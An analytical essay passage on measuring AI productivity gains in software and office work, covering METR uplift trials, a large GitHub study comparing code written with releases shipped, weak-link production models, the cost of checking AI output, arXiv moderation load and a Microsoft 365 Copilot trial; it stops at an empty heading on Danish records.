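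TFD then made a rough correction, which gave a saving of about 20%. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample. These assumptions deliberately lean towards a high figure, and TFD does not present 20% as a best guess. But the correction cannot account for savings beyond those in the sample, and cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 would be far beyond them.

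Some of these tasks arguably should be left out because, like the eight-hour literature reviews in Cunningham's example, they may be work that nobody would have done by hand. The 33% in the example is correct only if the developer would have done all ten tasks anyway. METR later distinguished uplift on old tasks from uplift on new tasks, a distinction that is central to the dispute over Anthropic's estimate.

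The bias changes what a trial implies for a whole sector. In the earlier example of the programmer, doubling the speed of coding raised the sector's output by about 0.7%. If AI cuts coding time by only 5%, the programmer produces 1.5% more and the sector gains about 0.06%. If the true cut is 33%, the programmer produces 11% more and the sector gains about 0.4%. An economist who trusted the trial's smaller estimate would not be surprised to see almost no rise in sector output, even though most of the possible gain had not appeared.

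The experimenters' choice of tasks tended to push results up in the early trials, but in METR's second trial the participants' own choices probably pushed the result down. A trial can therefore understate the gain as well as overstate it, so the gap between its result and the sector data can be too small or too large.

### A trial without a group that lacks AI

Developers can't withhold tasks if the researchers set the task, and they have less reason to stay away if everyone gets AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, uses both ideas. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active time to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model) run faster. Counting only active time also avoids some of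 the measurement problems that arise when agents work while their user does something else.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is the gain from a better model over an older one, not the gain over working without AI, which METR's first two trials tried to measure and which is needed to estimate sector-wide gains. The design also brings back a weakness of the early experiments, because the researchers chose the task, and making a script run faster is unusually easy to score.

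## Code written and software released by 100,000 GitHub developers

METR measured how long developers took to finish an issue, and the company trials of Copilot counted pull requests. Neither tracked the code through to a release that users install. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) did so for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. AI tools increased the amount of code they wrote many times over, but software releases rose by about 30%, and total use of new apps in the big app stores did not rise.

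### From a line of code to a release

GitHub records software work in units that build on one another. Developers write lines of code in files and save related changes together as a commit, with a short description. One or more commits make up a pull request. Each project has its own repository, and its owners occasionally publish a release, a numbered version packaged for users.

Demirer and colleagues measured each developer's weekly output at all six stages. For releases, they counted the projects that published a version that week and that the developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks.

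The study compares three generations of tools. Autocomplete is Copilot as it was in 2022. The interactive agents are Claude Code, Copilot's agent mode and Codex when a developer works alongside it. The autonomous agents, which GitHub and OpenAI launched in May 2025, take an assigned task, work on a remote computer and hand back a finished pull request. Microsoft supplied records of who used Copilot and when. The other tools leave public traces. For example, Claude Code reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer's first edit to such a file is a good sign of when they adopted the tool.

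### Comparing each adopter with a developer a year earlier

Adoption of these tools was not randomized. Developers often try a new tool when they start a big project, so their output would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools, had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the eleven weeks before that.

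The comparison group came from a year earlier because by 2025 many developers used AI without leaving a public trace, so a group from the same year could have included many AI users. Developers who had not adopted AI by then may also have been less active in ways the data do not show.

The event study aligns all the pairs by week of adoption and tracks how each person's output changed relative to their own earlier average. The tool's effect is the adopter's change minus the partner's. Before adoption, the two groups' output moved in parallel. Adopters' output then jumped for a few weeks while they tried out the tool, so the main estimates use weeks 21 to 30.

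Demirer and colleagues used a different method for autonomous agents, because agents make no commits before a developer adopts them. They expressed the agents' commits as a share of the developer's previous output.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
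| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

With interactive agents alone, developers changed 741% more lines of code and submitted 65% more pull requests, but their projects published only 20% more releases.

The last column adds the three gains to the starting level, which assumes that each generation's gain comes on top of the others. The gains come from different people in different years, and other evidence casts doubt on this assumption. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), which tracked repositories instead of people, found 36% more commits where an agent was the project's first AI tool. Where developers already used an AI code editor, commits rose by only 3%, and six months later they were lower than before.

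The total for releases includes no separate figure for autonomous agents. GitHub counts releases by project, so Demirer and colleagues could not tell how much of a release was the agent's work. The 20% for interactive agents probably includes some of that contribution already, because many of the developers behind that figure used both kinds.

### Whose output grew

Each figure in the table is an average of individual percentage changes. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%.

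With interactive agents, the least active quarter of GitHub developers made 217% more commits, while the most active quarter, who had been making about three-quarters of all commits, made 62% more. In a separate estimate that divided developers into tenths, those with the most commits gained 12%, and those whose projects had published the most releases gained nothing. The effect on lines of code ranged from an increase of more than 13,000% in the least active tenth to a slight decrease in the most active.

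The 20% rise in releases is therefore what happened to the average developer, and total releases by this group probably rose by less.

### Weak links

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory, a product's value is the quality of every step multiplied together. If ten steps each reach 95% of perfect quality, the product has 60% of its full value. Making one step perfect raises that only to 63%, while doing one step badly can ruin the whole product.

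In 2011, Charles Jones extended the idea from teams to whole economies, where a factory with good machines still depends on what he called weak links, such as the power supply and the roads. In 2026 he applied the argument to AI and concluded that even if machines do a group of tasks infinitely well, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1−s), where s is the share of spending that went to those tasks. With a share of 30%, the limit is 1.43, the same as for the programmer who writes code instantly at σ = 0.

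Demirer and colleagues apply this to the successive steps of one production process. At each step, a person combines the output of the step before with effort of their own, for example by reading through a set of commits and deciding whether they belong in the program. Call the growth of the earlier step's output G and the weight of that output θ (theta). If θ is 0.75, then 1% more code coming in raises the output of the next step by 0.75%. With human effort unchanged, this step's output grows by the factor

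G′ = [θ·G^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − θ]^(σ/(σ−1))

This expression describes the programmer's week when all other work stays at its previous level. Applying it repeatedly gives the gain in releases that results from a gain in lines of code.

To estimate σ and θ, the researchers used only the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps with writing lines and nothing else. Any gain further along must therefore have come through the earlier steps. The best fit was σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, which turns the formula into G′ = (0.75/G³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Starting from 3.28 times as many lines, it gives the following gains:

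| Step | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Repositories | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

Most of the gain disappears at the first step. The formula also implies that writing code even faster would bring almost no further gain. With infinitely many lines of code, files would rise by 59%, and releases would still rise by only 9%.

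Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the formula allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these agents also help with later steps. In their model, AI can augment a step by making a person's own effort more productive, as when an agent summarises a change for the person reviewing it. It can also automate a step by producing the output itself, but then only the output that someone has reviewed counts. If an agent produces thirty changes a day and a developer can review ten, only the ten reviewed changes count.

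It therefore matters where a tool enters the chain. Autonomous agents deliver complete pull requests, which are only two steps from a release, and their effect on pull requests is larger than their effect on commits. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) interprets the results as a bottleneck moving from writing code to the steps after it. If later tools also automate those steps, the gap between gains in code and gains in releases should narrow. Better models may also help. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits was steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

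The calculation holds human effort at the later steps fixed. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb instead let a worker spend the time freed by automating one task on the others, and so do them better. Suppose a worker has four tasks of an hour each, quality rises in proportion to time, and a machine takes over one task without loss of quality. The worker can then spend a third more time on each of the remaining three, which improves the product by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. In this model, automating one task changes the gain from automating the next, so a firm may gain little until it automates several together. Workers can also earn more after partial automation, because they now do the steps that limit everything else.

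How far this applies to software depends on whether more time helps. An extra hour may improve a review, but it doesn't shorten the wait for someone else's approval. Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and move resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software. In effect, firms would be choosing to move effort to the bottleneck, which the formula leaves out.

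### A simpler version of the same argument

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas doubts that software has a neat production line, since a single commit can change fifty files. He recasts the results with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share P of a job becomes S times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − P + P/S) times as fast. This is the formula for the programmer's week at σ = 0.

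Demirbas treats the gain in commits as the speed-up in coding (S) and the gain in releases as the speed-up of the whole job, then solves for coding's share of the job (P). He gets 35% for autocomplete, 32% for interactive agents and 36% for all the tools together. If P stays near 35%, even instant coding could raise releases by only a little over 50%. He finds these estimates of P believable because developers spend roughly 20% to 40% of their week writing code.

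The estimated share of the job that AI speeds up stays at 35% only if the calculation starts from commits. Starting from lines of code gives 13%, 19% and 24%, so the share seems to grow with each generation. That is closer to what Demirer and colleagues argue, and it would mean that the ceiling is rising.

### How firm the estimates are

To check whether busy spells explain the results, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer). They identified Docker use by the appearance of a file, as with Claude Code. Docker may make developers more productive, so they treat its effect as an upper limit on the bias.

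Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits, while those who adopted interactive agents made 109% more. This large difference supports the view that agents increase coding. The evidence on releases is weaker, because Docker's adopters had 12% more releases and adopters of interactive agents had 20% more. If all of Docker's gain is bias, agents account for only about 8 percentage points of that 20% increase.

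The check casts the most doubt on the autocomplete estimates. People who adopted Docker changed 183% more lines of code and people who bought GitHub Pro changed 179% more, not far below the 228% for autocomplete. Docker adopters also had larger gains than autocomplete users in files, pull requests and releases. Lines of code evidently vary so much that this method finds large gains in them for almost any tool.

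The σ estimate of 0.25 rests on autocomplete alone and depends heavily on the steep drop from lines to files. If the calculation leaves out lines and starts from the 51% gain in files, a σ of 1 fits the remaining steps about as well. With θ at 0.7, it predicts gains of 33%, 22%, 15% and 10% for those steps, against measured gains of 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. At σ = 1, there is no ceiling on the gains from more code. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised and the exercise suggestive. Their estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, but it adds little independent support for that figure.

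The shrinking itself is better supported, since the rises of 109% in commits and 20% in releases do not depend on any model. It could still mislead if releases are a poor measure of output. With 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases, each release might contain over a third more changes, so the release count might understate what users get. Many web services also update continuously and never publish a numbered version. The release data include only developers whose projects had published a release before adoption, which for Claude Code is 2,800 people out of about 17,000.

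GitHub also records what people produced but not how long they worked. If agents make programming more enjoyable and people do more of it in the evening, commits go up but output per hour may not. This is one way to reconcile the results with the slowdown in METR's first trial.

Demirer and colleagues also point to the company trials of Copilot, where random assignment produced a similar gain. However, their 36% gain is in commits, while the trials' 26% gain is in pull requests. The GitHub estimate for pull requests is 11%, which is less than half the trials' estimate but within its wide margin of error.

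### New apps and the people who might use them

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also gathered data on four marketplaces up to May 2026. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play had been falling for years, then rose from 42,000 to about 60,000 a month. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no change.

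The researchers then added up the use of each month's new apps over their first three months, counting installations for Android and Chrome and ratings for Apple, which does not publish downloads. Total use stayed flat for Apple and Android and kept falling for Chrome. Over 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

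One explanation is that the extra apps are not very good. AI makes it easy to build an app that a store will accept, but someone still has to test it, polish it and work out what people want. Easier publishing may also attract projects that nobody would have bothered with before.

Another explanation is that users have not found the apps. Search rankings and word of mouth can bring only so many apps to people's attention, and the number of new apps has grown much faster than the attention available. Good apps may therefore wait a long time for an audience. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

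They also argue that the growing share of barely used apps rules out the possibility that users are finding apps that suit them better. That seems too strong. If 21% of new apps reached ten ratings before and 14% do now, a 50% increase in new apps would leave the number reaching ten ratings unchanged. So the number of apps that found some users may not have fallen.

Later figures for Apple's App Store point the same way as the study. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley) reports estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower that the number of new apps fell 48% between 2016 and 2024. It then grew 30% to about 600,000 in 2025. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) puts the number at about 560,000 for the first half of 2026, double that of a year earlier. Downloads rose just 2% over those six months, according to *App Store added nearly as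 many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026).

Sensor Tower has no access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from data it collects itself, as MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns. Its count of new apps, which works out at 93,000 a month, is easier to trust than its download figures because Demirer and colleagues found a similar number using another supplier's data.

If downloads really are almost flat, demand limits the sector's gain even where production does not. People have limited time to spend on their phones, and an app that takes users from another app adds little to the total. Demirer and colleagues cite a contrasting case from Amazon's bookshop, where Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI tripled the number of new books between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but readers still benefited from the many extra titles that each sold a few copies.

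### Software outside the public record

Most paid programming happens in private. According to Microsoft's records for November 2025, public traces identify only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent. Those people did 73% of their work with the agent in public, so the study describes them well, but the other 76% may be different. Company developers usually have colleagues who must approve each change and customers who depend on the product, which could make the bottlenecks tighter or lead to more of the code being used.

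The closest evidence on firms is a 2025 study by DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, which *Beyond Code Generation* compares with the GitHub results. Organisations that used more AI delivered more changes and had less stable software, though this too is a correlation. The finding fits the GitHub pattern of more releases, but companies also have to repair what breaks, and review and upkeep reduce the gain further.

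App stores and GitHub releases also miss software that people write only for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) considers customers who use AI agents to build a replacement for a product they had been paying for, and notes that Demirer and colleagues did not measure whether anyone cancelled a subscription as a result. When a customer does cancel, the customer saves money and the software industry's sales fall, but no new release or download is recorded.

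## Checking costs and fading gains in open-source projects and at arXiv

Someone has to review code before a project can release it, and this is one likely reason why the GitHub developers' releases rose so much less than their code. A short formula gives the cost of checking for a single task. If a worker hands the task to an AI tool, checks the result and does the work by hand whenever the result is unusable, the expected time is

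prompting time + checking time + (chance of failure × time to do the task by hand)

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, prompting takes 5 minutes and checking takes 15, and 30% of the time the AI fails and the worker has to do the task by hand. The expected time is 5 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes, so AI saves 22 minutes. If checking takes 40 minutes and the AI fails just as often, the expected time is 63 minutes and the worker loses 3.

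AI saves time only if prompting and checking together take less than the chance of success multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. In this example, that product is 42 minutes. The AI has to succeed more than a third of the time if the check is quick, and more than three-quarters of the time if it is slow. Asking the AI to try again doesn't change this condition. If every attempt had the same 70% chance of success, repeating attempts until one succeeds would take 29 minutes on average with the quick check and 64 with the slow one. In practice, a model that has failed once often fails again for the same reason.

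| Minutes per task | Prompting | Checking | Redoing by hand | Later repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 5 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 38 |
| Slow check | 5 | 40 | 18 | 0 | 63 |
| Quick check, AI never fails | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Quick check, a third of failures slip through | 5 | 15 | 12 | 18 | 50 |

A better model fails less often, but even with a perfect one this task would take 20 minutes, including 15 for checking, unless the worker used the output without checking it.

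The last row assumes that checking misses a third of the failures and that each of these takes three hours to repair later. The worker records 32 minutes, but the total is 50, and the other 18 may fall on a colleague months afterwards.

How long checking takes depends on the work. A marketer can read a press release in a minute, but a change to a large, old program may break something in a distant file, and finding out can take as long as writing the change. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects so well that they worked quickly by hand, which left little time for checking. If the AI had succeeded on 44% of whole tasks, roughly the share of its suggestions that they accepted, it would have saved time only if prompting and checking took less than 26 minutes for every hour of work by hand.

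The failure rate also depends on who judges the result. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems real problems from open-source projects and grades their answers with automatic tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and judged many that had passed the tests not good enough to merge. They asked for changes because some code did not work, some broke other code, and some was badly written.

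Suppose a model passes the tests 60% of the time. With the quick check, the 60-minute task then takes 44 minutes. If maintainers reject a third of the changes that pass, the success rate falls to 40% and the task takes 56 minutes, so the saving shrinks from 16 minutes to 4.

### The projects that adopted Cursor

Problems that a check misses stay in the project and can slow down later work. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the editor that most developers in METR's first trial used. They dated adoption by a project's first file of instructions for Cursor's agent, much as the GitHub study did for Claude Code. They left out projects with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, to exclude toys and coursework. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

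For comparison, the researchers chose 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had been similarly active over the previous six months. They used these projects and the adopters' earlier months to estimate what each adopter would have produced without Cursor, then subtracted that estimate from its actual output.

In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. Commits were 15% higher in the second month. After two months the gain had disappeared. Averaged over all months after adoption, lines added rose by 29%, and commits rose by 3%, which is too small an increase to distinguish from zero.

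He and colleagues measured code quality by scanning each project with SonarQube, a program that flags likely faults and estimates how hard the code is to follow. Warnings rose by 30% and estimated complexity by 42%, and both stayed high after the burst of new code had ended.

Warnings and complexity are both totals for a whole project, so they rise as it gets bigger. Size accounts for the extra warnings, so Cursor users were not producing more of them per line. But complexity was still 9% higher than in projects of similar size and pace. This may matter less than it used to, because the measure reflects how hard code is for people to read, and agents now do some of the reading.

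### Gains that fade and gains that grow

He and colleagues consider two explanations for the short burst. One is that the added complexity slowed later work. They estimate that more complex projects do add less code in the following month, but complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain from Cursor. It rose by 42%, so it can explain only part of the fall.

The other explanation is a novelty effect, in which developers start out using a new tool eagerly and on the tasks it does best, such as quick prototypes. They then reach work where it struggles, get tired of correcting it and use it less. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions, which gives this explanation some support. The evidence is limited because a project is by definition active in any month when someone edits those files, and projects where Cursor worked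 well were more likely to keep using it. The result doesn't show what the projects that gave up would have gained by persisting.

Some of the burst may also have had little to do with AI, since people often pick up new tools when they are busy, as the Docker comparison in the GitHub study suggested. To check that the burst was not simply a sign of projects being abandoned soon afterwards, He and colleagues counted only months with at least ten commits. The burst still appeared, though more weakly.

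In the GitHub study, by contrast, developers using interactive agents were still making far more commits months after adoption. Differences between the studies partly reconcile the two results. Demirer and colleagues followed people rather than projects, so a developer who lost interest in one project and started another still counted. Their data also include later and better tools. Their comparison group worked a year earlier, when fewer people had AI, while many of He and colleagues' comparison projects probably had developers using Copilot or ChatGPT. The Cursor estimate is therefore the gain from adding Cursor to whatever AI people already had.

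Measured uplift depends heavily on how long a study runs. A company that judged Cursor by its first month would have reported 55% more commits, while one that averaged over a longer period would have reported almost no increase.

Gains can also grow as people learn where a tool helps and how to instruct it, in which case a short trial would understate them. The best evidence that gains don't generally fade is the customer support study, in which the gain lasted. The assistant was built into the software those agents used all day, and their employer kept it there. Volunteers on open-source projects, by contrast, can drop a tool the first time it annoys them. He and colleagues expect that companies may see a different pattern.

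There is much less evidence of a large gain from practice. The ten developers who took part in both METR trials did better with AI in the second, but their tools had improved in between. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain rose only when a better model arrived, which suggests that the model caused the increase, not practice. New models will also come out during any study long enough to show people learning. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the newest model to beginners and experienced users at the same time. If both groups gained equally, practice would not be the cause.

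People can also lose skills by using AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding the library and reading and debugging code that used it. Participants who asked the AI for explanations or adapted its suggestions themselves kept up, unlike those who simply delegated to it.

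Aouad and colleagues build a model in which the loss of skill can outweigh the help from AI. Workers gain skill through effort, and better AI leads them to make less effort. At any given level of skill, more help from AI raises output, but over time there are fewer skilled workers, and average output can fall. Something similar can happen without any loss of skill if the AI is unreliable. A worker who expects good help puts in less effort, so when the AI fails the result is worse than it would have been. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often the conditions under which output falls hold. If they hold in programming, the harm will show up in checking, because people who understand the code less will take longer to check it or miss more errors.

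### Agent-written changes in review

The formula also leaves out who checks the work. In open source, the author of a change and the person who reviews it are often strangers, and AI saves time mostly for the author.

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, describe an extreme case from earlier research by Li and colleagues. One developer submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 of their own over three years. If each needed 15 minutes of review, the 164 agent-written requests would take a maintainer 41 hours.

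Li and colleagues examined 7,122 pull requests in popular projects. Maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, especially for new features and bug fixes, but handled those from OpenAI's Codex faster. Another earlier study, by Watanabe and colleagues, covered 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, according to He and colleagues, and nearly 55% went in without revision, according to Popescu and colleagues. Most rejections had to do with the project's circumstances, not faults in the code.

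These acceptance rates may overstate the quality of the agents' work. Popescu and colleagues found that agents do most of their work in projects with very few stars, where the same person may both assign the work and approve it. Code may also need rework after it is accepted. In about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025, written by people or by one of five agents, developers later changed or replaced more of the agents' code than of the code people wrote. Some of this may reflect the kind of project, since small new projects change quickly whoever writes them. Any part that reflects quality is the later repair work in the last row of the table.

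### Papers at arXiv

Academic publishing has a similar division of labour. arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before journal review, and volunteer moderators check that each paper meets its standards. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that AI removed a practical limit on how fast people could write papers. Moderators previously had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded that limit.

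arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The number took eight years to double and then two years to double again. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Even if a moderator needs only five minutes for a paper, the increase since 2024 adds about 1,650 hours of volunteer work a month.

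A count of papers is a poor measure of research output, for much the same reason that lines of code are a poor measure of software. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv on a rise in "thin papers of narrow scope" and in single studies split into several papers. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a fairly small share of authors submit many weak papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

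The submission count does not show how much of the growth is extra research. Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), and some of that growth must come from more people working on AI. Some researchers also use AI to analyse data and write code, so they finish real studies faster. Boboris agrees that AI speeds up parts of research.

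arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

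Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, another record and 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the cap by, and the cap was never likely to reduce the total much, because most researchers write fewer than two papers a month. It also applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects that large collaborations can take turns submitting. A better test would be whether moderators now spend less time on the most prolific submitters and whether good papers wait less.

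Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science on record depend on how much time moderators have, when it should depend on how much science people do. Researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and someone who does so honestly hits the same limit as someone who floods the archive. Avasthi is describing a bottleneck, because if writing papers gets much faster and moderation doesn't, then papers wait, moderators check them less carefully, or arXiv rations them.

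Little of this would appear in productivity statistics. Preprints are free and the moderators are unpaid, so the statistics include neither the extra papers nor the extra hours of checking.

### Automating the check

AI can also speed up checking, and in some kinds of work it may eliminate most of it. The strongest example is formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that software has a certain property and a small, trusted program checks every step. This method used to be too slow for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

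Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source code libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A person can trust such a proof without reading it and has to check only that the proved property is the one they care about, so checking time no longer grows with the length of the code.

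The properties were narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. Testers normally run such programs on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether anything crashes. Claude proved they would not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, assuming the computer behaves like a mathematical model of a particular chip and operating system. This is a far stronger guarantee than testing provides, but it doesn't cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach, or establish that the library does what its users want.

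No program should crash, so the researchers did not need to write a separate specification for each library. A company that wanted to prove that its billing software charges customers correctly would first have to define "correctly" precisely, including all the exceptions. For much ordinary software, nobody has written such a definition. A proof checker also could not help arXiv's moderators much with thin papers, since a correct result can still be trivial.

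Language models can also review code by reading it and commenting, as a colleague would. Anthropic offers such an automated reviewer with Claude Code. In the slow-check example, a reviewer that cut the worker's own checking from 40 minutes to 10 would reduce the total from 63 minutes to 33. If it also let through a third of the failures, each taking three hours to repair, the total would be 45 minutes, still well under the 60 minutes the task takes by hand. The saving would disappear only if the average repair took about five and a half hours. Popescu and colleagues note that earlier studies found the usefulness of AI reviews varied, so a team would need to know how many errors its own reviewer misses before relying on it.

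FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, gives an idea of how much a human reviewer would still object to. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks had established that models can write correct code, and that the useful question now is whether a maintainer would merge it. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how grading worked in that version. Each change was checked against tests the agent had not seen and a maintainer's written criteria, which covered whether the change worked, broke anything else, and followed the project's style and conventions.

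Cognition released a harder test, FrontierCode 2.0, in October 2026. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November and reported that it scored 49.1%, the highest of the models it compared. If that score were the chance of success on the 60-minute task, the expected time would be 51 minutes with the quick check and 76 with the slow one.

Ordinary work should go better than this, because the benchmark consists of hard problems. Hard problems also take people longer, so checking can take longer and still save time. If a problem takes a developer eight hours without AI, then with 5 minutes of prompting, an hour of checking and the same failure rate it would take a little over five hours on average, about 36% less, even though the developer would throw away half of what the AI produced.

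## Time saved by office workers in a Microsoft trial and in Danish records

Programmers need colleagues to review their code, but office workers depend on each other in more ways, through meetings, shared documents and approvals. Two large studies looked at how AI changed office workers' ordinary weeks. One was a randomised trial in which Microsoft's software logged what people did on their computers. The other linked Danish workers' survey answers to official records of pay and hours. Both suggest that workers with AI saved about 3% of their working time on average, but neither could measure what their employers produced.

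### Email, meetings and documents at 66 firms

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is a different product from GitHub's coding assistant of the same name. It summarises email chains and drafts replies in Outlook, transcribes and summarises video meetings in Teams, and drafts text in Word. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences and handed out at least 50 at random. The trial lasted six months at each firm, and the logs recorded time and activity but not the content of the work. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft.

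Many people used the assistant only occasionally, and the average worker with a licence opened it in 41% of the weeks. Dillon and colleagues therefore give one estimate for everyone who received a licence and another for those who became regular users because they received one, meaning that they used the assistant in at least half the weeks.

| Per week | Before the trial | Change, everyone with a licence | Change, regular users |
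|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours on email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

The changes in the last three rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The saving on email appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial, unlike the brief increase in output in projects that adopted Cursor. Regular users saved an estimated 31% of their email time. This estimate is based on the assumption that only regular users saved time, so it is too high if occasional users did too. The 1.3-hour figure does not depend on this assumption.

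The software treated email as continuous until 15 minutes passed without the worker opening another message, so someone who checked the inbox every ten minutes while writing a report appeared to be doing email the whole time. Workers with the assistant grouped their email into fewer sessions, which gave regular users almost four more hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. Part of the measured saving may therefore come from fewer interruptions, not less time spent on messages.

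Workers used the assistant most often in Teams, but their meetings took as much time as before. Regular users finished documents that several people had worked on about three days sooner than the usual twelve days, but finished documents they wrote alone no faster. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable using AI to follow co-workers' edits than to draft text.

### Why meetings did not get shorter

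One possible explanation is that AI made meetings more useful, so people moved other work into them and used up the time saved. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, give the example of holding more brainstorming sessions. The other explanation is coordination, since workers can reorganise their own inboxes alone but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. Dillon and colleagues favour the second explanation because the first would have changed the mix of meetings, which stayed almost the same.

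For the median worker in the trial, 12% of close colleagues had a licence for the assistant, which usually meant one person. Suppose four people could replace a meeting with an AI summary only if all four had the assistant. If 12% of workers had access, spread at random, a worker with the assistant would find that the other three also had it in about one in 600 meetings. At 37% access this would happen in one in 20 meetings, and at 90% in nearly three in four. With so few licences scattered at random, almost every meeting would still take place, even if the tool could replace all of them. A trial that gives the tool to random individuals can therefore miss gains that appear only when a whole team has it.

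Dillon and colleagues looked for evidence of the coordination explanation by comparing workers with many and few licensed colleagues, and found no significant difference. But even in the group with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of colleagues had access on average, so the explanation is still plausible and the trial could not really test it.

Use of the assistant varied widely between firms. Workers with a licence used it in 6% of weeks on average at one firm and in 75% at another. Workers' employer explained more than twice as much of the variation in use as their previous work habits did.

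### Danish survey answers joined to pay records

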